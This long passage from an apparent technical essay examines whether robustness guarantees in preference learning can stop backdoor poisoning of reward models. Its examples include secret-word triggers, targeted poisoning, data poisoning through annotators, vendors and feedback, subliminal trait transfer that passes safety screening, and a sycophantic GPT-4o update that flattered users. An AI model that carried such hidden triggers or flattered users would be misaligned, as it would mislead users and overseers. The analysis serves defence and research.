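
The second premise depends on which prompts the average covers. A model that misbehaves when the prompt gives the year as 2024 may pass every test written in 2023, but a year later the trigger will appear in its prompts all the time. An average over its 2024 prompts would expose the problem. If the trigger were instead a secret word known only to the attacker, it would be rare in both years.

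### What the bandit bound allows for 212 pairs

A regret guarantee can leave room for an attack as large as the one with 212 poisoned pairs among about 42,500. The bound of Di and colleagues is of order d√T + dC, with both terms divided by the same constant. With T = 42,500 and C = 212, the clean term is about 206d and the corruption term is 212d before that division. Up to constants, the attack adds about as much to the bound as ordinary sampling error does.

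Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Regret adds the shortfalls of both responses, so it can grow by at most 2 per round. A learner that chose the worst responses to all 212 triggered prompts would add at most 424 to its regret. With 10 features, the bound is about 4,180, ignoring constants, so the learner could fail on every triggered prompt and use only about a tenth of the regret the bound allows.

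This is only an illustration, because a neural reward model is not a linear bandit. Rando and Tramèr's reward models end in a linear layer, but that layer's inputs come from a language model with billions of weights, which training normally changes too. Standard training also lacks the uncertainty weighting that the bound relies on.

### If the attacker also chooses the prompts

One reply is that some regret bounds hold for any sequence of prompts, including one written by the attacker. If the attacker keeps using the trigger, the resulting losses count toward the total regret. He and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a learner that receives a new set of options each round, with no assumptions about how those sets arise.

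This generality can weaken the bounds. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) compares bounds for an adversary that moves before the learner and has a budget C the learner doesn't know. The corruption term is of order d⁴C if the options change arbitrarily and d^1.5 C if they are independent draws from one distribution. The second is about 316 times smaller when d = 10. The algorithm in He et al. achieves dC for arbitrary options, but it has to know C.

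The reply works against an attacker who uses the trigger often. With d = 10, T = 100,000 and C = 300, He and colleagues' bound is about 6,160, ignoring constants. An attacker who put the trigger in 50,000 prompts therefore couldn't make the learner lose a full unit each time. The learner would get honest feedback in at least 49,700 of those rounds and would learn from it how to respond.

However, an attacker who needs to use the backdoor only 100 times adds at most 100 units to the learner's total loss, well within the bound. The bound also assumes that the learner keeps learning. If training ends before the attacker first uses the trigger, the total excludes the later losses and no honest feedback corrects the model. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the labels on triggered prompts were also false during training.

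Judging the learner by its worst outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. In Ni and Lai's bound, the corruption term is proportional to 1/α, where α is the fraction of outcomes, starting from the worst, used to judge the learner. Focusing on one prompt in a million would require an α of 0.000001. With 10 features, a single flipped label would then add about 10 million to the bound, far more than the total reward at stake in 100,000 rounds.

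### A trigger as a direction without coverage

Guarantees for fixed datasets depend on coverage, and a secret word is a clear case of missing coverage. Suppose a reward model describes each response by two numbers. One is its harmfulness, h. The other equals h if the prompt contains the secret word and is 0 if it doesn't. (A feature that recorded only the presence of the word would have no effect, because both responses answer the same prompt and the feature would cancel in the comparison.)

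Training on honest labels gives the first feature, a response's harmfulness h, a weight of −1, so more harmful responses score lower. The second feature equals h when the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. It is always 0 in clean data, so any weight for it fits equally well. If poisoned pairs push that weight to 2, a response to a triggered prompt scores −h + 2h = h, and more harmful responses score higher. The scores on ordinary prompts don't change.

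Zhang and colleagues measure coverage by ξ, the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix. It is the lowest value, over all directions in feature space, of the clean records' average squared component in that direction. In the example, ξ is zero because the second feature never appears in clean data.

Their bound on the loss contains a term proportional to ε/ξ, so it is uninformative unless ε is at most ξ. When ε is larger, the adversary can corrupt all the evidence about the direction that the data covers least. To raise ξ to ε in the example, a developer would need at least 212 honest records containing the secret word, as many as the attacker has poisoned.

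With many features, ξ is small even without a trigger. If feature vectors have length at most 1, their average squared components along d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/d. With d = 4,096, the bound allows a corrupted share of at most 0.024%, or about 10 pairs in 42,500. It could allow 212 pairs only if there were 200 features or fewer and the data covered all directions equally. Under Mandal and colleagues' condition, the limit with 4,096 features is about 8 pairs.

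The argument from rare triggers fails when coverage is good in every direction, because Zhang and colleagues can then bound the error in the learned weights, which limits the error on every input, however rare. But full coverage means that the clean data already contain evidence about the trigger, and a developer who doesn't know the secret word can't check whether they do. Newer theory still relies on coverage, and *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) also measures it with feature covariance matrices.

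### What weaker coverage can rescue

Full coverage is a strong assumption, since real datasets leave out many possible responses. So Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on how well the data cover a single comparison policy. When situations and actions can be listed in a table, they measure this coverage by dividing how often the policy produces each situation-action pair by how often the pair appears in the data, then taking the largest ratio. If that ratio is finite, the learner can compete with the policy, even without data on responses the policy would never give.

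This helps with ordinary gaps in the data but not with a secret word.

| Where the trigger appears | Coverage ratio for triggered prompts | What the bound implies for them |
|---|---|---|
| In one prompt in a million, both in use and in clean data | 1 | Complete failure adds a millionth to the average loss |
| In use, but never in clean data | Infinite | No guarantee |
| In neither | 0, by convention | They don't count |

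The algorithm behind this bound could help because it is pessimistic and subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of any response with little data. If the only evidence about harmful responses to triggered prompts is a poisoned share ε of the data, the penalty on those responses exceeds the maximum reward, so the learner wouldn't rely on its estimates for them. But with ε = 0.5% and 10 equally covered features, the penalty on ordinary responses can also exceed the maximum reward, ignoring constants and noise. The learner then has no useful estimate for either kind of prompt.

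*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) bounds the loss from any given starting point instead of averaging over starting points. For a chatbot, the starting point is a single prompt, so the first premise of the argument doesn't hold here. The corruption part of the bound is the total corruption times a coverage coefficient, divided by the number of records. The coefficient is large if few records resemble the prompt.

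As a simplified example, suppose 212 of 42,500 records contain the trigger. The coefficient for a triggered prompt is then about 42,500/212, or 200. If all 212 are corrupt, the bound is 212 × 200/42,500, or about 1, which is the maximum loss. If 2,120 records contain the trigger and 212 of those are corrupt, the bound falls to 0.1. The guarantee now covers the individual prompt, but only if most of the records for similar prompts are uncorrupted.

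### Spare capacity for a backdoor

The two-feature example is a small case of a general result. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) study when a classifier that fits its training data perfectly can be accurate on clean inputs but wrong on triggered ones. They define *memorization capacity* as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs on which a classifier could give any answers the attacker wants while staying correct on clean data. A backdoor is possible exactly when this capacity is at least one, counting only sets of inputs that the available triggers can produce.

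If clean data use only s of a linear classifier's d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share can approach zero as the clean data grow. The attacker may not need to know which dimensions are free, because a random direction usually works as a trigger when d is large enough compared with s.

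Linear classifiers can have zero spare capacity when the clean data fill a solid region in every dimension, but more flexible models may still have some. Suppose a classifier divides a line into segments and alternates between two answers from one segment to the next. If it can switch answers two more times than the task requires, it can give the wrong answer at one chosen point and the right answer everywhere else. If the data are spread evenly along the line, the probability of drawing exactly that point is zero, so the classifier's average error is zero.

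Manoj and Blum also show that a developer who knows the set of possible triggers can sometimes defend against a backdoor by training on each example with the trigger that causes the most error. If the dataset contains too much poison, this training fails to reach a low error, which reveals the corruption. For images, the possible triggers might be all small changes to the pixels. For text, a developer would have to specify the triggers in advance and could easily leave out an emotional tone or a file path.

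### Poison aimed at one prediction

A stricter standard is robustness to *instance-targeted poisoning*, in which the adversary sees the test input before poisoning the data. The training set and one test example come from the same distribution. The adversary inspects both and replaces up to a fraction η of the training set, and the learner then has to classify the test input. The adversary can therefore tailor its attack to each input, whereas in ordinary poisoning it must use one corrupted dataset for all inputs.

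*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best achievable error is of order ηd when some available rule classifies clean data perfectly (the *realizable* case). Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the available rules can assign every possible combination of labels. A linear reward model with d features ranks pairs by a rule of VC dimension d, which matches the earlier use of d. The factor d arises, as it does for other fixed datasets, because the adversary can concentrate all its corruption on one of d equally common questions and so corrupt a share dη of the evidence about it.

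People disagree about which response is better, so preference data belong to the *agnostic* case, in which no rule is always right. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that the adversary can then raise the error to about √(dη) above the best rule's error, ignoring logarithmic factors. With η = 0.5% and d = 10, the realizable formula gives 5% and the agnostic formula gives 22%. At d = 200, both reach 100%.

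The square root comes from cases where the two answers are almost equally likely. Suppose a learner sees many tosses of a coin and has to guess one more, and an adversary may change 1% of the tosses it sees. To do well on clean data, the learner should mostly guess tails if the coin lands heads 40% of the time, and mostly guess heads if it lands heads 60% of the time. Its rate of guessing heads therefore has to rise from near 0 to near 1 as the coin's rate of heads goes from 40% to 60%. If we divide that range into ten steps of two percentage points, the learner's rate must rise by about 10 percentage points in at least one step.

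The adversary picks a coin in the middle of that step. If the hidden toss is heads, the adversary changes 1% of the visible tosses to make heads look rarer. If it is tails, the adversary changes 1% to make heads look more common. This lowers the learner's accuracy by about 5 points. By the same reasoning, the loss for other values of η is of order √η.

A learner that always follows the majority does much worse. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads is within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time, so changing 100 tosses can usually reverse the majority. The adversary can make this learner wrong about 98% of the time, compared with half the time on clean data. Hanneke and colleagues prove that in the agnostic case every deterministic learner has a weakness of this kind.

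Chornomaz and colleagues avoid it by choosing a rule at random, with a probability that falls smoothly as the rule's training error rises. Altering a few examples then changes each rule's probability only slightly. Ordinary training is also partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, but developers don't design that randomness to limit how much poisoned examples affect predictions.

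Even this stricter standard doesn't rule out a backdoor triggered by a secret word, because the test input comes from the same distribution as the clean data. The theorems limit the share of ordinary inputs on which an attacker can force a mistake. If one input in a million contains the trigger, failing on every such input adds only a millionth to the error.

### Certificates for single predictions

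A certificate applies to a single prediction instead of an average, so it doesn't matter how rare the trigger is. Hanneke and colleagues define it as a number k attached to a prediction, guaranteeing that the prediction would stay the same if an adversary replaced any k training examples. A developer could refuse to act on predictions with a low k. A prediction with a high k can still be wrong, though, because the certificate guarantees only stability.

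One way to produce certificates is to split the data into separate groups, train a model on each and take a vote. Replacing one example affects one group, so it changes at most one vote. If there are 25 models and they all agree, no 12 replacements can change the prediction, because at least 13 models would still vote for it.

To use this method to certify a ranking against 212 replaced pairs, a developer would need at least 425 models that all agree. A dataset of 42,500 pairs would give each model 100 pairs. Honest annotators often disagree, so 425 models trained on so little data would rarely be unanimous. With fewer models, each would have more data, but the method couldn't certify against as many replaced pairs. Certifying a chatbot's answer is harder still, because the models would have to vote on open-ended text.

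For trimmed DPO, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* bounds how far label flips can move the model's parameters and its overall policy, provided that training stays near the starting model. These bounds don't certify the response to any particular prompt.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Good average performance can even help a defender who examines each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which an attacker changes a function's answer on a trigger while changing its answers on at most a share ε of inputs. The defender receives a function and an input and must decide whether the input is a trigger. With unlimited computing time, the defender can do this reliably if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

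The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function and trains a fresh model on those labels. If the two disagree about the input being checked, that input may be a trigger. The sample must be small enough to miss the altered inputs but large enough to train an accurate model. With a VC dimension of 10,000 and ε of one in a million, a sample of 100,000 contains no altered inputs about 90% of the time, and the fresh model errs on at most about 10% of ordinary inputs. Repeating the process and taking a majority vote makes the decision more reliable.

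The condition is very demanding for large networks, because their VC dimension is typically at least as large as their number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, ε would have to be far below one in 7 billion. The exact method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence works for every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute.

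The result also requires the attacker's method to work for a trigger drawn at random from ordinary inputs. Without this requirement, an attacker could choose the original function and the trigger together and make the altered function look perfectly normal. Rando and Tramèr's attack worked with all seven triggers they tried, so it doesn't depend on one particular word. But they chose those triggers themselves, and several were strings that almost never appear in ordinary prompts.

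## Whether the rest of the data is clean

A guarantee against 1% corruption of preference labels typically also assumes that the other 99% come from one true reward function. Under this assumption, annotators can disagree only at random, so their errors average out as the dataset grows.

Errors that annotators share don't average out. Suppose each annotator is wrong on 10% of pairs. If three annotators make independent mistakes, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of pairs. If all three copy their answers from the same chatbot, the vote is wrong on 10%, and adding more annotators who use that chatbot doesn't help.

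Preference data come from several kinds of source, each with its own limits on an attacker and its own reasons for shared errors.

| Source | What limits one attacker's share | Why errors might agree |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | Identity checks and caps on labels per person | The same instructions, or the same chatbot |
| Labeling vendors | How much work the developer gives each vendor | The same pay rules, reviewers and tools |
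| Public datasets | How much of each dataset the developer uses | One publisher, or several datasets built from the same material |
| Product feedback | How many accounts one person can run | A common taste for agreeable answers |
| AI-written labels | Access to the judging model or its instructions | One model makes every judgment |

### Annotators and the companies that hire them

Mercor recruits professionals to produce training data and has had OpenAI and Anthropic as customers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", reports that about 30,000 people work through the platform each week. One worker had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. Other workers reviewed the output. Managers never said whose model the data would train, which would make it hard for a dishonest worker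 to target a particular developer.

That worker's first project had several hundred people on it. If 300 people split the work equally, each would supply about 0.3% of the data, not far below the 0.5% that disrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward models.

A developer can also limit its exposure to any one vendor. The labeling company Scale AI accounted for only a small fraction of OpenAI's total when OpenAI began to phase out their work together, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). But a weakness at a vendor can affect many annotators at once. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reported that Scale kept project materials for major clients in online documents that anyone with the link could open, and some were editable. An outsider who changed the labeling instructions could have influenced every annotator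 who followed them, without editing any labels directly.

Carelessness is easier to document than sabotage. Futurism, relaying an *Inc.* report based on internal documents, describes a Scale project for Google between March 2023 and April 2024 in which contractors submitted gibberish, false information and GPT-written reasoning, and many were still paid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among the working conditions of US data workers. All of these could encourage shortcuts.

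Gibberish does fairly limited harm if it works like random noise, which shrinks reward gaps without reversing them. Answers copied from a chatbot can do more harm because they are biased in the same direction. In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for this. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) adds that the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for such shortcuts.

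Even permitted use of AI produces shared errors. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 annotators produced more than 7,000 annotations, some after seeing a language model's suggestion. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels toward the model's. When the researchers graded a model against the AI-assisted labels, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who checks labels with the same model the annotators used could therefore find high agreement and miss the errors that the annotators and the model share.

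### Public datasets

The publisher of a preference dataset can control all of it, so the developer's main protection is to mix it with other data. Mixing works less well if the other data come from the same source. Two datasets drawn from one internet forum, for instance, could contain the same manipulated votes.

People can also manipulate the material before a publisher collects it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) traces whether content that attackers insert into public web pages survives filtering before training. The injected text influenced base models at every size tested, although larger models retained less of the effect after supervised fine-tuning. The experiment concerns pretraining text, but preference datasets built from public discussions, such as Stanford Human Preferences, are similarly exposed.

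### Honest ratings that reward the wrong thing

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

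Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 1.5 points ahead. If the main signal gets 80% of the weight and user ratings get 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.5 points, but with equal weights the flattering answer wins by 0.25.

This could have happened without any false ratings. If users reported exactly what they liked, both the corruption budget C and the corrupted fraction ε are zero, and a robust algorithm would have learned their preferences accurately and produced the same problem.

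The usual tests didn't catch it either. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and gave more weight to the positive results.

An attacker could use the same channel on purpose. Hillel and colleagues simulated a user who prompts a model to choose between a true and a false statement, then upvotes the false one. They tested the attack on false financial news, varying the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false answer in 73% of multiple-choice tests, up from 34% before training. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, not their share.

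This is some evidence that clean feedback doesn't dilute such an attack, but the test used a training method that learns from single ratings, not preference pairs. When Hillel and colleagues repeated their fictional-animal attack with DPO, they reported 11% on multiple-choice tests, compared with up to 65% for the single-rating method.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone deliberately poisoning a production preference dataset. The spam at Scale looks like carelessness or an attempt to get paid for little work, the GPT-4o update rewarded what users liked, and Hillel and colleagues ran their attack in a laboratory. But the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened, because developers rarely publish their preference data and a backdoor that works as intended leaves the model's ordinary behavior unchanged.

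### When one model judges everything

A developer who uses a language model to write or judge training data has, in effect, a single annotator. If that model is faulty, every example comes from a faulty source.

The fault can pass to another model through subliminal learning, the effect by which lists of numbers taught a model to answer in German. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. A teacher model told to love cats continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers, train a student model on the rest, and ask the student for its favorite animal. Sometimes the student also says cats. In a version with a 7-billion-parameter model, reported in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the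 untrained model and 2.9% for a student of a neutral teacher.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that the teacher's preference acts like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity. In every list, this vector slightly changes how likely the teacher is to write each number. A student that learns to imitate the lists learns the same vector. In the paper's experiments, the student learned it even when the trait never showed in the student's answers.

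A robust algorithm then has no clean remainder to recover. Trimming the 1% of lists that fit worst leaves the other 99%, which came from the same teacher, and no single list looks wrong. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering data by meaning may not be enough, and cites evidence that hidden traits can survive paraphrasing. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

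The effect can be fragile, however. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the adapter used in training and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. With one adapter size, a student trained to prefer wolves named them in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% when it used none. The rate without training was 8.9%. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect in a 160-million-parameter model after training all its weights, so adapters aren't necessary.

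Preference labels can carry a trait too, even though each one holds only one bit of information. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a neutral student wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A judge scored each list by how much its likelihood rose when the judge's instructions included a love of some animal. The lists with the largest and smallest rises became the better and worse responses in a preference pair. DPO on these pairs moved the student toward cats almost as far as training on a cat-loving teacher's own lists did (5.5 against 6.5 on the same scale), and swapping the labels moved it away from cats. The effect was weaker for pandas, and the main method needs access to the judge's internal probabilities.

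That judge compared its biased and neutral scores, which a normal judge wouldn't do. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used a standard reinforcement learning method instead. The student made eight attempts at each prompt, and training favored those that a biased judge scored above the rest. The student picked up the judge's animal preference in 17 of 48 combinations of model, task and animal. The effects were small, roughly a 7% change in how likely the student was to name one animal relative to another. Judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers also passed on those traits.

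Using a judge from a different model family may help, since Kim and Choi detected no transfer in that case. But it isn't a complete defense. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the training prompts cover a broad range of topics, as in Phantom Transfer.

### Annotators who exaggerate

An annotator might misreport preferences to make the model suit their own tastes, without wanting to damage it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give an example with two annotators and two responses, A and B. The learner estimates each annotator's rewards and picks the response with the higher total.

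| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 2's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Reward that annotator 1 reports | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both annotators are honest, the learner picks A. By pretending that A is worthless, annotator 1 gets B instead and gains 0.25, while annotator 2 loses 0.5.

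This takes only a modest change in the labels. Suppose each of the two annotators compares A with B 1,000 times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotator 1 would choose B about 562 times when honest and about 679 times when exaggerating. The exaggeration therefore changes 117 of the 2,000 labels, or about 6%. Half that number would be enough to make A and B tie.

Suppose 40 annotators all exaggerate this much. Each one's labels still look plausible, but all 40 sets come from a false reward function, so the developer has no honest group to compare them with. Each annotator changes 117 of every 1,000 labels, so ε is about 12% if we count only the changed labels, and collecting more data doesn't change it. At that ε, the condition for Mandal and colleagues' strongest bound allows at most 6 features.

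Honest disagreement causes a similar problem. If both annotators in the example tell the truth, annotator 1 chooses A 44% of the time and annotator 2 chooses it 62% of the time. Someone whose rewards were the average of theirs would choose A 53% of the time. If a theory treats this average as the one true preference model, about 9% of each annotator's honest labels count as corrupt. The two deviations nearly cancel in the pooled data, but a worst-case bound for a given ε is the same whether or not they cancel.

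A single strategic annotator can do much more damage in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one annotator can make an existing method's policy almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

A *strategyproof* method gives no annotator a reason to lie, whatever the others report. But in the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best achievable total benefit with k annotators, or at most 2.5% with 40. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

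Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that policies can adjust each feature independently. Their method estimates a separate set of reward weights for each annotator, takes the median of each weight, and then chooses a policy pessimistically. If five annotators have weights of 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2 for some feature, the median is 1. If the last annotator reports 100 instead, the average rises from 1 to about 21 but the median stays at 1. But if most annotators exaggerate in the same direction, the median moves too.

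The method also needs a lot of data from each annotator. Leaving out constants and coverage, its loss is about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where d is the number of features, k is the number of annotators, and n is the number of labels per annotator. With 10 features and 40 annotators, the first term is 0.5. Each annotator would have to label 64,000 pairs to bring the second term down to 0.5.

### Limiting how far every source can stray

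A newer kind of bound drops the clean remainder altogether. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, let M sources label each of K comparisons and allow every label to come from a slightly wrong preference model. If p*ₖ is the correct probability of preferring the learner's response in comparison k, and pₖᵐ is the probability for source m, then each source must satisfy

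Σ |pₖᵐ − p*ₖ| ≤ ω,

where the sum runs over all K comparisons. A source can be slightly wrong every time or very wrong occasionally, as long as the total stays below ω.

When the learner knows how its actions affect the environment, regret is of order √(K/M) + ω for K comparisons and M sources, ignoring logarithms and the number of features. The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as sources are added. With 100,000 comparisons and 10 sources, it is 100. ω also reaches 100 when the sources are off by an average of 0.1 percentage points. At 1 percentage point, ω is 1,000, and adding sources hardly improves the bound.

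No algorithm can avoid the second term. Suppose one response beats a reference response 51% of the time and another does so 50% of the time, but every source reports 50% for both. Each source is off by at most one percentage point per comparison, so over 100,000 comparisons ω is 1,000. The labels contain no information about which response is better, so the learner picks the worse one about half the time, adding 0.01 to its regret each time. Its total regret is about 500, or half of ω.

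Treating all the labels as unbiased can be far worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a standard method has regret of order ω√K. With ω = 100, that is about 32,000, compared with about 200 for their algorithm, again ignoring constants. Like He and colleagues' algorithm, theirs gives less weight to uncertain comparisons so that small biases don't build up.

The sources' biases may all point the same way, but their random errors must be independent. If 10 annotators copy one chatbot's answer, they provide no more information than one annotator, and the sampling term rises from 100 to about 316.

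The same limit ω also applies to every source, so the worst source determines it. A vendor that lies in most comparisons makes ω proportional to K, which makes the bound useless even if the other nine vendors are perfect. A steady bias, such as users' taste for agreeable answers, has the same effect. Such bounds therefore suit data whose sources are all nearly right, and a median is a better fit when a few sources are badly wrong.

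### Counting compromised sources

For attacks, it often makes more sense to assume a limit on compromised sources than on bad examples. The developer would assume that an attacker controls at most b of M sources and can make them supply anything. A judge model then counts as one source whether it labels a thousand pairs or a million. The limit also doesn't depend on how many examples a backdoor needs, which matters because one vendor could easily supply a few hundred.

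This only helps if the learner limits each source's influence. If the learner pools all the data and one vendor supplies 40% of it, compromising that vendor means an ε of 40%. Voting could limit this influence if each model learns from a different source. In the voting scheme described earlier, 212 replaced pairs could change up to 212 votes. With one source per model, 212 pairs from the same annotator would affect only one vote, and a unanimous vote of 25 models would withstand 12 compromised sources instead of 12 replaced examples.

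Source counting can even stop a secret-word backdoor in the earlier two-feature reward model. Only the attacker's data contain the word, so with a small penalty on large weights, the other four sources in a group of five would each give the trigger feature a weight of 0. If the attacker's weight were 2, the median would still be 0. Neural reward models don't have such separate features, so the method would need to be tested on them. Taking the median also discards real knowledge that only one source has, such as a specialist's judgments about a rare disease.

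Sources are also hard to define. Ten vendors whose workers all use the same chatbot are effectively one source for any error the chatbot makes. In product feedback, each user could count as a source, but most give too few ratings for a developer to estimate their individual preferences. A budget of this kind also doesn't describe the GPT-4o update, where no source had to be compromised.

To enforce a budget counted in sources, a developer would need a record of each pair's origin, including:

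- the accounts that wrote the prompt and chose the label, and the vendor responsible for them
- the exact version of any model that wrote a response or judged it, with its full instructions
- the version of the labeling guidelines in force at the time
- every later change to the pair, in a log that the vendor can't alter.

These records are only useful if the accounts belong to different people. A dishonest vendor could spread its labels over hundreds of invented workers, so a developer that can't verify the workers itself should count the whole vendor as one source. Undisclosed chatbot use is harder to detect, because the records would show 300 annotators even if one model had made most of the choices. A developer could look for it by including pairs on which popular chatbots are known to make mistakes and checking which annotators make the same mistakes.

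Good records also make repair simpler. If a source turns out to be compromised, the developer can remove everything it supplied and retrain from a point before the model saw that data. Without records, the developer has to inspect the data to find the bad examples, and none of the 11 defenses that Draganov and colleagues tried did this reliably.
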